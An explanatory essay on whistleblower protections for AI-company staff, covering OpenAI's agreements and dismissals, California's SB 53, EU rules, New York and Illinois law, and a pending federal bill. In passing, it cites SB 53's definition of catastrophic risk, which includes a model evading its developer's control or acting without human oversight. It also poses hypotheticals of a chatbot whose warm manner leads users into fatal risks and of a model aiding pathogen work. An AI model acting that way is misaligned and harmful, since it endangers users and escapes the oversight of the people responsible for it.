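An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". OpenAI also pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. Its response partly addressed the request for an internal channel but did not address the request about going public.

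Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for offering few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage concerned Microsoft's early use of GPT-4 in Bing. Microsoft denied this at first but later reversed its denial, so the complaint had more substance than it seemed to at the time. The signatories' confidentiality agreements may explain why they said so little.

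### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the company's agreements. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids companies from impeding people who want to report a possible securities violation to the agency.

A letter to Altman from the Office of Senator Warren (2024) quotes four alleged violations in OpenAI's agreements with staff. According to the allegations, the agreements forbade criticism without exempting reports to the SEC, and required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also allegedly required staff to keep the agreements confidential and to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

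These are allegations, and OpenAI's later changes do not prove that the old agreements broke the rule. The complaint also shows how little law the employees could rely on. Their underlying worry was that OpenAI was developing AI recklessly, but they had to base their complaint on securities regulation.

OpenAI told senators that its employee handbook now prohibits retaliation and makes clear that staff can report to any government agency. Warren and her colleague Lori Trahan asked which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an agreement an employee had signed. The answer matters because a worried employee may pay more attention to a signed contract than to a handbook. California has since settled part of the question by prohibiting AI developers from making contracts that block certain safety reports.

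### Dismissals that have two explanations

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Platformer described him as "reportedly fired for leaking".

That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing sensitive material. He had also sent some directors a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said the company told him this memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his claims.

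The two sides seem to agree that he shared a document outside the company. They disagree about whether OpenAI would have fired him for that alone, which is often the central question in a retaliation case.

A dismissal in January 2026 raised the same difficulty. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. The timing justifies a closer look at the case but doesn't establish why she was fired.

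US whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to employers and public authorities. If the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed did give secrets to a private organisation, these laws would probably offer them little help, however serious the risk they wanted to discuss.

### Whom SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The law builds on the state's general whistleblower law, which already let any employee report a legal violation to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. SB 53 expanded what AI staff can report. For example, an engineer can now tell the authorities that her employer has misled the public about following its safety framework.

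Some staff also have the right to report a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits this right to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An employee who tests models for dangerous capabilities clearly qualifies, but a designer who sees an alarming test result may not.

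LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that information security staff could also qualify, because the theft of a model can count as a critical safety incident. Courts may have to decide who qualifies. Contractors have no protection under either law unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees. This is a serious gap, since AI companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models.

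The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
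- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

LawAI objects that this threshold is high and hard to calculate. A foreseeable risk of 49 deaths falls short of it, and so does a huge cyberattack directed by a person. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that a flaw will lead to 1,000 deaths. The statute does not specify how likely a disaster must be for the risk to be "material". She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger qualifies, not proof, but she still risks a court interpreting the word differently.

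### One report that qualifies and one that doesn't

Suppose the engineer tests models for biological misuse. She finds that a released model gives expert-level help with making a dangerous pathogen when users write in a particular language. Her managers decide not to fix the problem until the next scheduled update, six weeks away.

Her job makes her a covered employee, biological weapons are on the list, and a single attack could kill more than 50 people. She can tell a manager, use the company's anonymous channel or go straight to California's attorney general, even if no rule requires the company to fix the problem faster. If the company promised in its published framework to block such answers, she can also report a breach of the framework, and so can any of her colleagues.

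Now suppose she learns that the chatbot's warmer manner has encouraged hundreds of people to take dangerous risks, and that 60 of them have died in separate accidents. Managers have looked at the figures and lawfully decided to keep the chatbot as it is. The number of deaths exceeds the threshold, but they did not happen in a single incident. The chatbot didn't help with a weapon, commit a serious crime on its own or escape anyone's control.

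SB 53 therefore does not protect her report of the danger itself. To be protected, she would have to find a law that the company had broken, perhaps by making false claims to customers about safety. The executive dismissed in January 2026, who had objected to a product's effect on children, would probably have had the same problem, because that effect does not fit the definition of a catastrophic risk.

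### What the internal channel must do

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a reasonable way to report these dangers and violations anonymously within the company. A large frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

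If a report qualifies under SB 53, the company must give the person who made it monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done in response. This duty applies even though OpenAI's policy promises less. The law's reference to an "investigation of the disclosure" also implies more than OpenAI's informal review of safety concerns, since the company could hardly give meaningful updates without looking into the facts.

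At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. In 2022, an OpenAI director learned of a skipped safety review from an employee who stopped them in a hallway. Quarterly updates would be a more dependable way for directors to learn of such problems, as long as someone is willing to report them.

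Developers must also tell covered employees about these rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. AIWI found that OpenAI's January 2026 policy did not commit to monthly updates, quarterly reports or the required notice. But the policy does not limit the anonymous channel to particular staff, which AIWI reads as a sign that OpenAI treats all its employees as covered. That reading may be too generous, because OpenAI could still argue in court that a particular employee was never covered, even if everyone can use the channel.

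Under SB 53, people can use the channel to report what they believe in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. An engineer who honestly passes on a rumour about a failed test could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her. LawAI also notes that the law does not explicitly stop companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters. Identifying them may not be hard if only 20 people can use the channel.

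### What happens if the company retaliates

Suppose the company removes the engineer from her team after she reports the biological risk. In court, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

This rule matters most in cases like Aschenbrenner's, where the employer can point to something else the person did. SB 53 does not apply to his case, which came before it. Had it applied, his memo to directors about weak security might have been a protected report, if he was a covered employee and the danger was grave enough. Sharing a document with outside researchers would not have been protected, but the company would have had to prove convincingly that it would have dismissed him for that even if he had not written the memo.

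California law also lets a judge order temporary relief before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would make other employees afraid to speak up. An appeal alone does not suspend the order. The court can award reasonable legal fees to an employee who wins.

The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its safety framework. A company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. An employee's lawsuit for damages is a more serious deterrent, but she has to be willing to spend months or years fighting a far richer opponent. AIWI warns that a company might also claim lawyer-client privilege over its discussions of her report, which could keep useful evidence from her.

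From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information every year about covered employees' reports. The information could provide the first public evidence of how often AI staff take concerns to the state, but it will not show how often they use their companies' internal channels.

### What the EU requires

Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, companies with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days. Within three months of the acknowledgement, they must tell the person who made the report what they have done or plan to do about it, and why.

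SB 53's monthly updates are more frequent than those the EU rules require, but the EU rules protect far more people, including contractors, job applicants, former staff, shareholders and people who help someone else to report. To be protected, a person who reports must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. If they suffer harm after reporting, the employer must prove that it had another reason for its action.

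The Directive covers breaches of EU law in certain fields, and it has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The engineer still has to connect her concern to a legal duty. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious effects on public health and safety. She could argue that a company that ignored dozens of user deaths had breached that duty. This argument is untested, but she would not have to show that the deaths came from a single incident.

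People can also report directly to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes a secure channel that the office opened in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to an AI provider, including contractors and shareholders. They can write in any official EU language and remain anonymous. Anonymity was especially valuable to early users because the Directive did not cover breaches of the AI Act until about eight months after the channel opened. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, the channel accepts reports about general-purpose models and about AI systems that the office supervises directly.

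CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a separate AI Office complaint tool that is open to the public. If the swimmer lived in the EU, he could use it without going through the company's help desk. But he would have to allege a breach of the AI Act, and one reckless answer is not obviously a breach.

### New York, Illinois and the bill in Congress

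New York's general whistleblower law suits the engineer's worry better than SB 53 does. It protects current and former employees and contractors, and it covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. LawAI notes that a risk of significant harm to a single person can be enough. A New York engineer could therefore argue that the law protects her report about the chatbot's encouragement of dangerous swims. The state's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier AI developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

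Illinois widened its general whistleblower law in January 2025. It now protects employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether they tell a supervisor or a government agency. Protection for an employee at an AI company can therefore depend on which state's law governs the job.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in May 2025, would create a national standard for protecting people who report concerns. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, failures to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, or security weaknesses that might let foreign entities acquire AI technology.

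The bill does not require a minimum number of deaths for a report to qualify. It would fit Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies very closely, and it might cover reports about a product that endangers children. People could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026).

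Twenty-two organisations backed the bill in a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, the bill's sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but it was still pending in early November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

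The new Congress may be more interested in the subject. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, seem eager to investigate technology companies. But Grassley is a Republican, and an interest in investigations does not guarantee votes for this bill.

Congress could also weaken existing protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a package of federal AI bills that, according to Trahan's office, would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced the whole statute, California's AI staff would keep their special protections only if the new law included its own. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who leads work on the package with Trahan, also co-sponsors the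 whistleblower bill, so he may want to preserve such protections.

### When people can go outside the company

Rules on outside reporting differ more than rules on internal channels. Some let an employee go straight to an authority, but in New York she is normally expected to try raising the concern with her employer first.

| Law | What people can report | Can they go to an authority first? | Does it protect disclosure to the press? |
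|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Yes, to the attorney general or a federal authority | Not explicitly |
| New York's general law | Violations of law and substantial, specific dangers to the public | Usually only after a good-faith effort to tell the employer | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Yes | In limited circumstances |
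| US Dodd-Frank Act | Securities violations | Yes, and they must report to the SEC to gain protection | No |

New York makes exceptions for emergencies and for employees who reasonably fear that their employer would destroy evidence. The Dodd-Frank rule comes from *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court held that the Act does not protect someone who reports only inside the company. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports, but it mainly covers employees of public companies. An employee could use either law for an AI safety problem only if the problem also involved something like misleading investors.

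OpenAI's own rules on outside reporting cover reports to Congress, whereas SB 53's phrase "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, according to LawAI. But a company's promise may be harder to enforce than a statutory right.

A protected report can also reach an office with little power to act on it, so the engineer could follow the statute and still not get the model repaired. The California Department of Industrial Relations advises people to call the attorney general's hotline, which passes each call to the appropriate authority. LawAI points out that if the danger breaks no law, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene, and that no federal agency has established that it is responsible for such risks.

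Going to the press is much riskier. According to the summary of the EU's exceptions in OpenAI's policy, the law may protect a person who speaks publicly if she has already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time. It may also protect her if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent or manifest danger, that an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that someone would destroy the evidence.

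SB 53 has no such exception, even for an imminent catastrophe. An engineer who gave a journalist an internal test report could be fired and sued for breach of confidentiality. Former staff who offer only their opinions are in a better position as long as they haven't signed away the right to criticise, which is why ending the non-disparagement agreements mattered.

### How broad the protection should be

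The main argument for broad protection is that employees can see problems that outsiders cannot. They may know that a test failed months before anyone is harmed, and a law that protects only reports of illegal acts will miss many new dangers. According to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, enforcement work that used information from the public has returned billions of dollars to the Treasury since 2019. That evidence comes from finance and consumer protection, where investigators can often check a tip against accounts or sales records. A warning that a model might one day escape control is harder to check.

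The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. This concern is fair when employees go to the press, because a description of how to train a model cannot be retracted once it is published. It is much weaker when they report to the state, because California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets before sharing a report with anyone else.

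They also worry that staff will bypass internal systems. When the SEC was designing its reward programme after the Dodd-Frank Act, the Association of Corporate Counsel and 270 in-house lawyers urged it to make people report internally first, according to SHRM. Whistleblower advocates replied that executives could then hide problems, and the SEC did not impose the requirement. A company can usually fix a problem faster than an agency can, but it may also be the source of the problem, so requiring people to report internally first would do the most damage in the worst cases.

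The hardest objection to answer is that protections for people who report could also cover mere disagreement. Two competent engineers can read the same test results and reach opposite conclusions about whether to release a model. If the engineer who was overruled could take every such dispute to a regulator, officials might struggle to find the serious warnings. SB 53 addresses this by setting a very high threshold, but that threshold also excludes 60 deaths in separate incidents, which few people would consider a mere disagreement.

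A better approach would be to set stricter conditions for protection the further the information travels. Protecting an honest internal report does a company little harm, even if the report turns out to be wrong, because the information stays inside the company. Protection for going to an authority could require reasonable cause to believe that there is a substantial danger, but not a prediction of how many people would die. Protection for going to the press could require an emergency or a failure by the authorities. The EU's rules come closest to this, although they still require a possible breach of law.

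### Whether most retaliation follows internal reports

AIWI warns AI staff that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figure comes from Kohn, Petit and colleagues. Their paper, *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, examined published decisions from 2010 to 2018 under the Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley Acts.

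In 102 cases, the record made clear how the person had reported. In 91% of them, the person alleged retaliation solely for reporting internally, while 5% involved only a report to the government and 4% involved both. A judge or other decision-maker had found illegal retaliation in 19 cases, 18 of which concerned internal reports alone.

The claim accurately describes these cases. Kohn and colleagues also conclude that people who report internally face higher rates of retaliation. Their numbers can't establish this, because a rate also depends on how many people reported each way without retaliation.

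The percentages correspond to about 93 internal cases and five external ones. If 20,000 people reported internally and 1,000 reported only to the government, the rates would be about 0.47% and 0.5%, so the two routes would be almost equally risky. If 10,000 people had reported only to the government instead, their rate would be 0.05%, and internal reporting would be about nine times as risky. The 102 cases are consistent with both assumptions. Since most employees probably tell a manager before they consider calling a regulator, most cases would involve internal reports even if both routes carried the same risk.

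Published decisions also leave out people who settled, never sued or never learned why they lost a promotion. The cases involve companies covered by securities law, not AI developers. The lead author is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. None of this makes the count wrong, but it limits what an engineer at OpenAI can conclude from it.

A confidential report to an authority can still be safer, since the employer may never learn of it, but less so if only a few people knew what the regulator is asking about. The figures are more useful to lawmakers than to individual employees. They show that a law protecting only people who go to the government would leave out most of those who end up in court. Neither SB 53 nor the pending federal bill is limited in this way.
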